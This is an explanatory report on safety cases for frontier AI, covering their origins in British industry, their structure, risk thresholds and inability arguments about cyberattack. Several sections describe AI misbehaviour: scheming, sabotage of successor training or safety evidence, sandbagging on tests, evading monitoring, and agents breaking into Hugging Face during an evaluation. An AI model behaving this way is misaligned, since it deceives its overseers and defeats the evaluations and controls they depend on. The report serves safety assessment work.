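# Safety cases for frontier AI systems: what they must argue, who should review them, and how much of the research budget they should get

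## What a safety case is and how AI developers came to write them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. British operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have had to write them for decades, as have companies that supply military equipment. Since 2024, researchers and a few developers have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their main concern is catastrophe, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The paper's list of possible causes includes models that help someone make a biological weapon and models that their developers can no longer control.

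### The definition and the documents around it

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-56, 2007). The standard requires a contractor to produce a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The case holds only for that application and environment, so a case for flying a helicopter over land does not cover flying the same helicopter at sea.

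Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: objectives that define what counts as safe enough, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope, or the conditions under which the case holds. The objectives must concern outcomes, so a developer that followed a design standard or ran the best available tests still has to explain why the result is safe enough.

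The ministry's guidance for its project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), distinguishes a safety case from a safety case report. The case is the whole body of argument and evidence, which engineers start at the concept stage and maintain while the system is in use. The report summarises the case for a particular milestone. The documents that AI developers publish as "safety cases" are usually closer to safety case reports.

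AI developers also issue several documents that overlap with a safety case:

- A safety framework is a company's policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a second document that applies parts of it to new Californian and European rules. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system. The case also has to defend the framework itself, by explaining why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough to deploy.
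- A system card, or model card, accompanies a model's release, describes the model and gives its test results. It may contain much of the evidence that a safety case needs, without an argument from that evidence to a claim about safety.
- A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risk from its models. It comes closest to a safety case, because it reaches a conclusion about risk and gives reasons, though often in a looser form.

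### Why the operator has to prove safety

British safety law has long mixed rules that prescribe a precaution with rules that set a goal and leave the means open. Regulations of 1965, for example, prescribed a precaution when they banned the use of a power press after a change of tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. The Factories Act 1961 set a goal when it required secure fencing around every dangerous part of a machine. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson 2002), an account by an Australian offshore safety official, describes the safety case as a mixture of the two. The law sets the goal, and the operator writes down how it will meet it. Once the regulator accepts the document, running the plant in any other way is an offence.

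The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, issued by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), traces the British regime to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which prohibits anyone from installing or operating a nuclear plant without a licence. One of the standard licence conditions requires an adequate safety case.

Disasters spread the method to other industries. An explosion at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 people, and British experts began to work out a policy for major industrial hazards. Their ideas influenced the European directive that followed the 1976 Seveso disaster in Italy. British regulations of 1984 required manufacturers to write a safety report covering their dangerous substances, the accidents that could happen and the measures against them.

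Offshore oil and gas stayed outside this development until the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that every operator should submit a safety case for each of its installations (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations followed in 1992, and the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reviewed their early effects in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, the operator had to prove in its safety case that it had identified the major hazards and taken measures against them, that the platform had a temporary refuge with means of escape, and that an adequate permit system governed the work on board.

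In each of these regimes the burden of proof lies with the company that runs or builds the system. Wilkinson argues that whoever creates a risk ought to manage it, and that only the operator knows the installation well enough to analyse it, since an inspector cannot be there all the time. As Buhl and colleagues put the resulting rule, the reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise. A regulator who finds the evidence thin can therefore reject the case without having to show that a platform is dangerous.

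Wilkinson thought the arrangement needed a competent, independent regulator with the power to stop the activity, and he knew of badly run installations whose safety cases made them look better than they were. Haddon-Cave, the judge who investigated the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft and its crew of 14, complained of "paper safety" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Although safety cases were in use long before AI developers adopted them, and most practitioners believe that they work, Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they do.

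### Claims, arguments and evidence

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that to show a system is safe, a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. In claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) notation, each of these has its own box in a diagram.

An oil platform provides a small example. Wilkinson tells of an operator that rethought its living quarters when it saw the offshore regulations coming. The danger was a failure of a riser, a pipe that carries oil or gas up from the seabed. The operator put new quarters on a separate support structure and joined them to the main complex by a bridge. It made the bridge 70 metres long because of what it predicted a riser failure would do. An engineer could set out the reasoning in four boxes:

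| Box | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A riser failure on the main complex will not kill people in the living quarters. |
| Argument | Fire and blast weaken with distance, and the quarters stand beyond the distance at which they would kill. |
| Evidence | A calculation of how far the effects of a riser failure would reach. |
| Evidence | A survey confirming that the quarters stand 70 metres from the main complex. |

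The 70-metre figure supports the claim only when combined with the argument that distance protects people, and a reviewer can challenge that argument separately from the measurements. Even if the survey is accurate, the claim might be false because wind could carry smoke across the gap. The calculation might also be correct when it is made but out of date a year later, if the operator connects a larger pipeline.

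AI researchers have sometimes drawn safety case diagrams without the argument that links the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique from the University of York, cites a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A reader of such a diagram can see the test results, but the diagram doesn't explain why they are enough to establish the claim.

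A full case repeats the pattern many times. It begins with a top claim, the statement about safety that the whole case is meant to establish. The writer splits this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it. Many engineers prefer goal structuring notation, a flow chart in which the claims appear as goals. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* presents both goal structuring notation and claim trees as ways of demonstrating a top-level claim. Nobody has settled how much of this structure and notation AI needs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the notation.

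### From British industry to frontier AI

By early 2024 several researchers and the drafters of a Californian bill wanted AI developers to give evidence that their models were safe, but they had said little about what that evidence should look like. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step procedure modelled on older engineering methods. The developer describes everything it plans to deploy and the setting, lists the outcomes that would be unacceptable, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the whole into subsystems, assesses what each could do on its own, and finally assesses what they could do together.

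For the arguments themselves they used an analogy. The AI system is a robber, a catastrophe is the theft of a diamond, and there are four kinds of reason to think that the diamond is safe:

- Inability: the system is not capable of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting, just as an infant cannot steal a diamond.
- Control: the system might cause a catastrophe if it were free to act, but the developer's restrictions prevent it, as a jail holds a robber.
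- Trustworthiness: the system could do the harm but reliably behaves as its developer intends, like a person who does not steal.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe, as the head of a security firm might vouch for the diamond.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models improved. A developer can make an inability argument only while its model is weak, and a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. They also rated example arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would hold for very powerful systems. No argument received the highest rating on all three.

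In October 2024 Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined how a company or a regulator would use a safety case. The developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator. They valued the method partly because a developer can choose the tests and precautions that suit a particular model, so the requirement does not go out of date whenever the technology changes.

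AISI started a research programme on safety cases in the same year. Its staff believed that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the time, so they set out to write "sketches", which spell out the arguments and evidence for one safety method and guess at the missing details. Its partners included two frontier AI companies and the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research. This work spread the idea quickly. Feakins and colleagues note that both the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, took their definitions of a safety case from the two papers of 2024.

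Companies first adopted safety cases by promising to write them for future models. In 2024, AISI found two such promises. Anthropic's sketch of its rules for more capable models included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's framework listed a "safety case with red team validation" among its precautions. A red team is a group that tries to break the safety measures. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a later Anthropic commitment to identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic now publishes this kind of reasoning in its risk reports.

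In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals against their developers' wishes. Publication allowed outsiders to examine the case, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a structured review that raised "important concerns" about it.

Specialists in the older industries doubt the AI version as a whole. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in nuclear power and aviation but leave out much of what engineers in those industries do. An aircraft engine is safe because of design decisions made over years, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument for its safety. AI developers often start a case when the model is finished and argue that the model is safe because testers found nothing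 wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that the record of the older industries doesn't support a version that drops the rest of the method. The objection is fair for most early work, which focused on the decision to deploy, although Clymer and colleagues did ask auditors to keep checking a case after release.

OpenAI has since proposed starting earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a company post of 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The post comes with initial guidelines on safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. The proposal meets part of the York objection, since a developer would have to argue for safety while it could still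 change the model. The standard is loose for now. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

A developer that adopts the proposal has to decide what to argue, who will check the argument and how much to spend on it. The argument depends on the model, because a case based on the model being unable to do something dangerous fails once the model can do it. British operators answer to a regulator that can stop their work, whereas Buhl, Hilton and colleagues expected AI safety cases to be most useful, at first, for decisions inside companies. British law ties spending to the size of the risk, and the sums can be large. Wilkinson mentions an offshore operator that spent about £6 million on faults it noticed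 while preparing its case. Proposals for AI more often name a fixed share of a developer's budget or computing power, and most would support safety work in general, not just safety cases.

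## Deciding what the case must show

A reviewer cannot test a top-level claim that a model "is safe". The writer has to specify the harm, the system, the setting, the period and the acceptable level of risk. For a model with extensive knowledge of biology, the claim might read, "For six months after release, people who use this model through our website, behind its filters, will not become significantly more likely to carry out an attack that kills thousands." This claim does not cover thieves who copy the model, employees who use it without the filters, or attacks after the six months. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case found problems with its scope.

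### The system, the setting and the period

Customers rarely use a bare model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI systems typically combine frontier models with other software, hardware and human operators. Tools can make a model more dangerous. The top tier of biological risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes models that could produce a biological threat without human help once they have laboratory equipment. Safeguards, such as blocking questions about pathogens, make a model less dangerous. A test of the bare model can therefore understate what an attacker with good tools could do, and overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the safeguards in place.

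Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accounts for tools by testing models with the kind of extra software and computing power that later products will probably give them. Safeguards such as filters are harder to count on, because a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run the model without them. A case that relies on filters therefore needs a supporting claim about theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of models able to help with weapons make "a strong argument" about both harm through the product and harm through stolen weights.

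The boundary is even harder to draw when other companies build on the model. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found no standard way to list what such a system depends on or who is responsible for each connection, and they expect risks to be missed where the parts connect.

What a safety case must show depends on the setting, because the people involved and the dangers differ. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (closed computing environments). In internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. In external deployment, it also has to guard against misuse by the public. A case limited to external deployment would miss the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents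 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The following month, OpenAI was rewriting its main safety framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

A case also needs a period of validity. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the developer reassess its most capable model on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. It adds lighter tests at trigger points, such as a new tool or a doubling of effective compute, a measure of the resources that went into training. OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A case should have such conditions as well as an expiry date, since one new tool can invalidate it in its first week. A developer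 that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download cannot end the period, so its claim has to hold for as long as people keep copies, even when they use them with tools that nobody has built yet.

### The risks that developers cover

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them and found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common concerns. Fewer companies covered loss of control, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it among the main risks.

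- Chemical and biological weapons: a model could give a novice knowledge that only specialists have. OpenAI's second tier begins where a model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known threat. Anthropic has a further threshold for novel weapons, which a model crosses if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
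- Cyberattack: a model could find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the company's "Critical" level for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down a model. Anthropic concentrates on sabotage. A model at work inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successor, or with the evidence about its own safety, and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe.
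- Automated AI research: a model that does researchers' work could bring all the other dangers closer. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that probably stems from automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If progress normally multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9 in a year, the doubled pace multiplies them by 81.

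Automated research does no damage by itself, so a top-level claim about it needs an extra step that addresses the harms it could lead to. While the model cannot do the research, the developer can say so and leave that step out. Once the model can, the developer has to show that the faster progress will not lead to one of the other harms.

The list also varies between companies and over time. Google and OpenAI include harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it. Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for cyberattack, though METR found cyber operations in an earlier version. Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy covers only a few "particularly salient" catastrophic risks. Because each developer chooses the categories in its framework,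 completing a case for every one can still leave other risks unaddressed.

### Harms that fall between the categories

Most frameworks separate misuse, in which a person intends the harm, from misalignment, in which the model acts on goals its developer did not want. Some dangers combine the two. For example, an employee might secretly train a model to serve him, and the model might later carry out a cyberattack on his behalf while his colleagues believe it follows the company's rules. A misuse case about outside customers would omit this threat, and a misalignment case might also omit it if its writer trusted the developers and looked only for goals that arose by accident.

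Google's rules leave part of this gap open. For misuse, they require a finding that deployment safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but only for external deployment. Google's security measures for the model weights apply earlier. Anthropic comes closer to closing the gap. It recommends that once models can automate research, a developer argue that no insider, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also argue that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, either because nobody has trained them "deliberately or inadvertently" to have dangerous goals or for some other reason. Anthropic makes these recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't.

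Plain error is another gap. A model that helps to run a chemical plant could misread a sensor and order the wrong valve open, with no attacker and no hidden goal. Under METR's template, developers consider hallucination (confident false output) and poor reliability when they choose which risks to analyse, and chemical and biological risk includes accidents as well as attacks. The template's four standing categories are cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and manipulation. An error that blacked out a power grid would fit none of them well, so the developer would have to add a category.

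Habli and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, approach the problem from the other end. Their BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") is a template for a case about the whole system in its place of use. It has four parts:

- An ethics argument justifies trade-offs between safety and other values, such as privacy and fairness, to the people affected.
- A system safety argument covers the hazards of the wider system, such as a vehicle or a hospital procedure, and the controls on them, including backup equipment and human oversight.
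- An argument about purpose-built models covers those trained for one task, such as spotting pedestrians, and justifies the data behind them.
- An argument about general-purpose models covers dangerous capabilities and the measures against them. Most of the work on frontier AI safety cases belongs here.

The parts depend on each other. In one of the paper's examples, a system recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Doctors know that a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can harm a patient whose pressure is already high, so the engineers penalise the model in training for recommending it in such cases. The clinical and technical claims therefore support each other. A case about dangerous capabilities alone would not cover this hazard.

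The York approach is better for plain error, because a mistake becomes dangerous only in a particular setting. It is harder to apply to a model that millions of people use for purposes its developer never hears about. The developer cannot analyse every hospital and chemical works before release, and the danger that a stranger will use the model to make a weapon does not depend on any of those sites. It seems workable for the developer to argue the general-purpose part of the safety case and for each operator of a critical system to argue the rest. Somebody still has to check that the operator's assumptions about the model match what the developer showed.

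### How bad is catastrophic?

The writer also has to say how large a harm counts, and published thresholds differ widely. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has the most detailed definition of any law. According to the archived copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm above a set size in a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the main policy that the company is now rewriting, reserves "severe harm" for much larger events.

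| Document | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage or losses above $1 billion, in one incident |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in one incident |
| OpenAI's preparedness framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
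| Anthropic's scaling policy | Existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, with no figure |

An accident that killed 200 people would exceed the legal threshold that applies to OpenAI but fall well short of the one in its own policy. The legal threshold was negotiated, and it went from more than 100 people in a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft to more than 50 in a later Assembly analysis.

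SB 53 covers an incident, however large, only if the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committed, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The law also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

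These conditions can exclude serious harms. A $2 billion cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs a model seems to fall outside the definition, because a human supervised the conduct. The definition also seems to exclude a thousand separate attacks that do $2 million of damage each, and it would usually exclude an accidental error by a model that runs a chemical works. A developer that used the legal definition for its top claim would inherit all these exclusions, so the claim should state the harm in full.

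### How much risk is acceptable?

Engineers in older industries often state an acceptance criterion as a probability. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

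AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Google considers a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's capability levels, reasoning that such a model lacks the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. Testers can apply this rule today, unlike a limit of one in a million. But risk also depends on conditions outside the model, such as how many people want to use it for an attack, and Ziosi and colleagues object that thresholds often neglect these conditions.

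Developers also compare a model with a baseline and count only the risk it adds. The result depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to what the tools of 2021 offered, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google allows a comparison with other models now available to the public, so a model may add little risk by this measure if a competitor has released a similar one with few safeguards. Updating the baseline as new models come out can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten models the risk is 2.6 times what it was. Anthropic tries to guard against this by committing to say when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

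British operators follow a standard called "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires them to take a further precaution unless its cost is out of proportion to the risk it removes. The nuclear figures combine this standard with a limit on probability. An operator may not run a plant whose risk is above the upper figure, must keep reducing the risk if it is between the two figures, and need do little more if it is below the lower one.

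Google's framework similarly calls for precautions "proportionate" to the expected impact of the risk, but it gives no figure above which a risk is intolerable. Anthropic's risk reports apply a different test, explaining whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. A very useful model could pass that test even if its developer had skipped a cheap precaution, which ALARP would not allow. ALARP is hard to apply to AI because engineers have no settled body of good practice for judging what is practicable.

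Google concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a safety case to explain how it had met the more subjective parts of its framework. The safety case should also cover the total risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks usually have developers accept or reject risks one at a time and rarely include a method for adding them up. A model just under a limit of one in 1,000 on each of four independent risks would have a combined risk of almost four in 1,000.

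### A ceiling of 1% a month

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, offered a rare numerical criterion. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a government could cap the risk that AI companies are allowed to create and have independent assessors measure it. Its example is "less than 1% existential risk per month", where an existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a similarly permanent disaster.

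A company that stayed exactly at the 1% monthly ceiling would impose a risk of about 11.4% a year, because the chance of getting through twelve months is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or 0.886. Over five years, the risk would be about 45%. If the ceiling applied separately to four companies, all four stayed exactly at it, and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 38% a year.

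Even for one company, the yearly risk is more than a thousand times the level at which British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death unacceptable, and the harm is far worse. Lifland and colleagues gave the number as an illustration in a tentative proposal. It would be very hard to defend as a permanent standard, but it makes more sense as an emergency limit for a short period when the alternative is worse.

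No track record could show that a model meets the ceiling. If the true risk of catastrophe were 1% a month, there would still be about a 5% chance of going 25 years without one, and developers replace their models long before then. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, and the usual way to assemble it is to split the path to disaster into steps and estimate how likely each one is.

Suppose assessors estimate a 50% chance that a model is capable of decisive sabotage, a 10% chance that it has goals that would lead it to try, a 20% chance that it evades monitoring in a given month, and a 50% chance that the sabotage then ends in catastrophe. The product is 0.5%, which is within the ceiling. If the chance of evading monitoring is actually 50%, the product is 1.25% and the model fails. Tests can inform the first three estimates, though a model capable of sabotage may also be capable of misleading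 the tests, and the last estimate rests almost entirely on judgement.

Researchers have made more progress with cyberattack. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks attack scenarios into steps, sets a baseline without AI, and uses test results to estimate how far a model changes each step. Its developers have applied it to nine cyber risk models. Loss of control has no comparable history to draw on. A company could show most credibly that it meets the ceiling when its model is plainly too weak to do the damage, because the first estimate is then close to zero. For stronger models, two competent assessors might give estimates of 0.2% and 5%, and the regulator would need a rule for deciding between them.

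Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective, which makes their rule vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. They favour it because it would reward companies for reducing risk by any means, including jointly switching to safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. The post *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* disputes the assumption, which it attributes to some people in AI safety, that companies will produce such cases for existentially dangerous AI and would behave very differently if they could not. If the post is right, a ceiling would have little effect unless someone outside the company could enforce it.

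### Who should set the criterion?

At present, developers mostly set their own risk thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use but lets them choose what those thresholds are. In aviation, Ziosi and colleagues point out, the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, decides how often a catastrophic accident is acceptable.

The leading developers do not argue that their present role should be permanent. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments must "ultimately determine" the rules and safeguards. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide whether each frontier developer's safety arguments are adequate.

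A company may weaken its own criterion under competitive pressure, as Anthropic did. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable absolute level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the third version of the policy, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would determine the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that honesty about such constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A regulator could remove much of this competitive pressure within one country by holding every developer to the same limit.

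The public should also be consulted, because it bears the risk and most people have no say in the companies' decisions. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for doing this, for instance through panels drawn from different groups. People without technical training can judge how much danger they would accept for a given benefit, though few could tell whether a laboratory test measures that danger. The British division of labour between regulator and operator would suit AI too. After consulting the public, a legislature or regulator would set the severity line and the tolerable probability, and the developer would choose the tests and precautions.

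## Arguing that a model lacks the dangerous capability

In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model is safe because, as Buhl and colleagues put it, it could not cause serious harm even if it attempted to. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls this the simplest and best-understood argument that a system will not behave in a certain way. Developers largely relied on it for the models of the time, whether or not they stated it explicitly.

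The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability doesn't depend on safeguards, so if it is sound, it applies whether the model is used by a customer, a careless employee or a thief who copied it. This holds only if the testers gave the model tools at least as good as any of these people could supply.

The difficulty is that the developer has to prove a negative. A single success is enough to show that a model can write a working cyberattack. A failure has several possible explanations: the testers may have given poor instructions, the task may not resemble a real attack, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. The developer tries to rule these out in five steps:

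1. Work out how the harm would happen, including who would act, by what means and against what target.
2. Identify the capability that each route to the harm requires.
3. Choose test tasks that stand in for that capability, and set the score that would indicate danger.
4. Elicit the model's best performance on those tasks.
5. Leave a margin between the model's score and the dangerous one, because the model or the tools around it will improve.

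### A tree of claims about cyberattack

Goemans and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, worked through these steps for cyberattack. They wrote a template with no test results, which a developer would fill in for a particular model. Its claims run from the general to the specific:

| Level | Claim | Support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. | Separate arguments about familiar and novel attacks |
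| Route | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. | Threat research, checked by outside experts |
| Test tasks | The model scores below the danger line on tasks that involve finding flaws and on tasks that involve exploiting them. | Experiments or expert estimates that link the scores to real skill |
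| Result | The scores are accurate and reflect the most that the model can do. | Independent review and a record of the elicitation |

Each route combines a type of attacker, a method and a target, so five types of attacker, six methods and four targets would give 120 routes. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers test at least the easiest routes, since a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage the harder ones.

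That shortcut assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on a family of models, gives a reason to doubt this. On one set of hacking challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved half of those the company rated at graduate-student level (14 of 28) and half of those it rated at experienced-professional level (6 of 12). A developer that tested only the easier group would have learned little about the harder one.

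Novel attacks are a problem for the template because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues address this with monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. This part of the case rests on the developer's ability to react, although the whole case is called an inability argument. They list two defeaters, or specific reasons for doubt: the harm could occur before the developer responds, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

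The template is also limited to models that help human attackers. Goemans and colleagues considered autonomous attacks speculative and left them to future research. But in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted without any human attacker, so a cyber case now needs a branch for the model acting alone.

### Do the test tasks represent the danger?

The template's test tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find text hidden in a computer system. They are easy to grade, but someone still has to show what a score means outside the exercise. The best evidence comes from testing people on the same tasks. Suppose that non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 40%. The claim holds if non-experts with the model solve 15%, but not if they solve 45%.

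Even with good baselines, the choice of tasks can be biased. Goemans and colleagues warn that a company eager to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on, and they suggest that outsiders check the selection. They also note that separate scores for finding and exploiting flaws may not show what a model could achieve by combining the two skills.

The tasks also have to match the route to harm. *Gemini 2.5* explains that a poor score on its autonomous hacking exercises can rule out that the model could fully automate an attack, but not that it could make a human attacker much faster. Google DeepMind built separate tests for that danger.

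An inability argument also needs tasks close to the difficulty at which the capability becomes dangerous, and developers have to keep replacing them as models improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 easy autonomous exercises, 11 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. According to its developer, the exercises gave little indication of how the model compared with its predecessors, because the easy and medium ones had become too easy and the hard ones were still too hard.

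Tests of knowledge support the argument only when the model fails them. Google DeepMind reasons that knowing the answers to its multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A model that cannot answer them is therefore less likely to be dangerous, but a perfect score does not show whether a model is dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every such test that the company reported, so these questions are becoming less useful for arguing that a model lacks the capability.

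### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. They rewrite the instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, add software that lets it plan and check its work over many steps, and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). Goemans and colleagues note that these additions can improve performance dramatically.

The effort testers need to make depends on the attacker in the claim. A few sensible prompts might be enough for a claim about novices, but a claim about governments requires the best known methods. Even those may fall short, because a government might have a secret collection of software flaws to train the model on. For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues say testers should continue until they see no more failures from trivial causes and further work brings little improvement. Testers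 should also follow public leaderboards to learn which methods work for others, and give their records to an independent reviewer.

The number of attempts also affects the result. In its test of key hacking skills, Google DeepMind gave its models between 10 and 50 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average has about a 78% chance of failing all 50. An attacker who could run it 1,000 times would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success. The low success rate offers little protection if the attacker can easily tell a success from a failure.

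Better prompts may not help if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. That judgement is now dated, because recent models often detect signs that they are being tested.

Their main remedy is fine-tuning. If a model solves 10% of the tasks before a short period of extra training and 60% after it, the model was probably capable of more than its first score showed. They argue that a scheming model could not resist such training without a sudden jump in its capabilities, which developers might notice by tracking capabilities from one model to the next. A small improvement is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to learn the method shown in the training examples but able to solve the task in a way the testers never considered. Fine-tuning can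 therefore expose sandbagging, but finding none is weaker evidence that the model isn't sandbagging.

### How much margin?

A safety case must hold until the next round of tests, so the developer needs a warning threshold below the score that would indicate danger. Suppose that score is 60%, scores rise by 5 points a month, the developer tests every four months, and better tools could add 10 points at any time. The developer should then set the threshold no higher than 30%, which leaves 20 points for progress between tests and 10 for better tools.

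Google DeepMind uses alarms of this kind, called alert thresholds. It aims to set each one low enough that if a model stays below it, no model is likely to reach the dangerous level before the next regular tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with high-impact cyberattacks, but the company judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on precautions.

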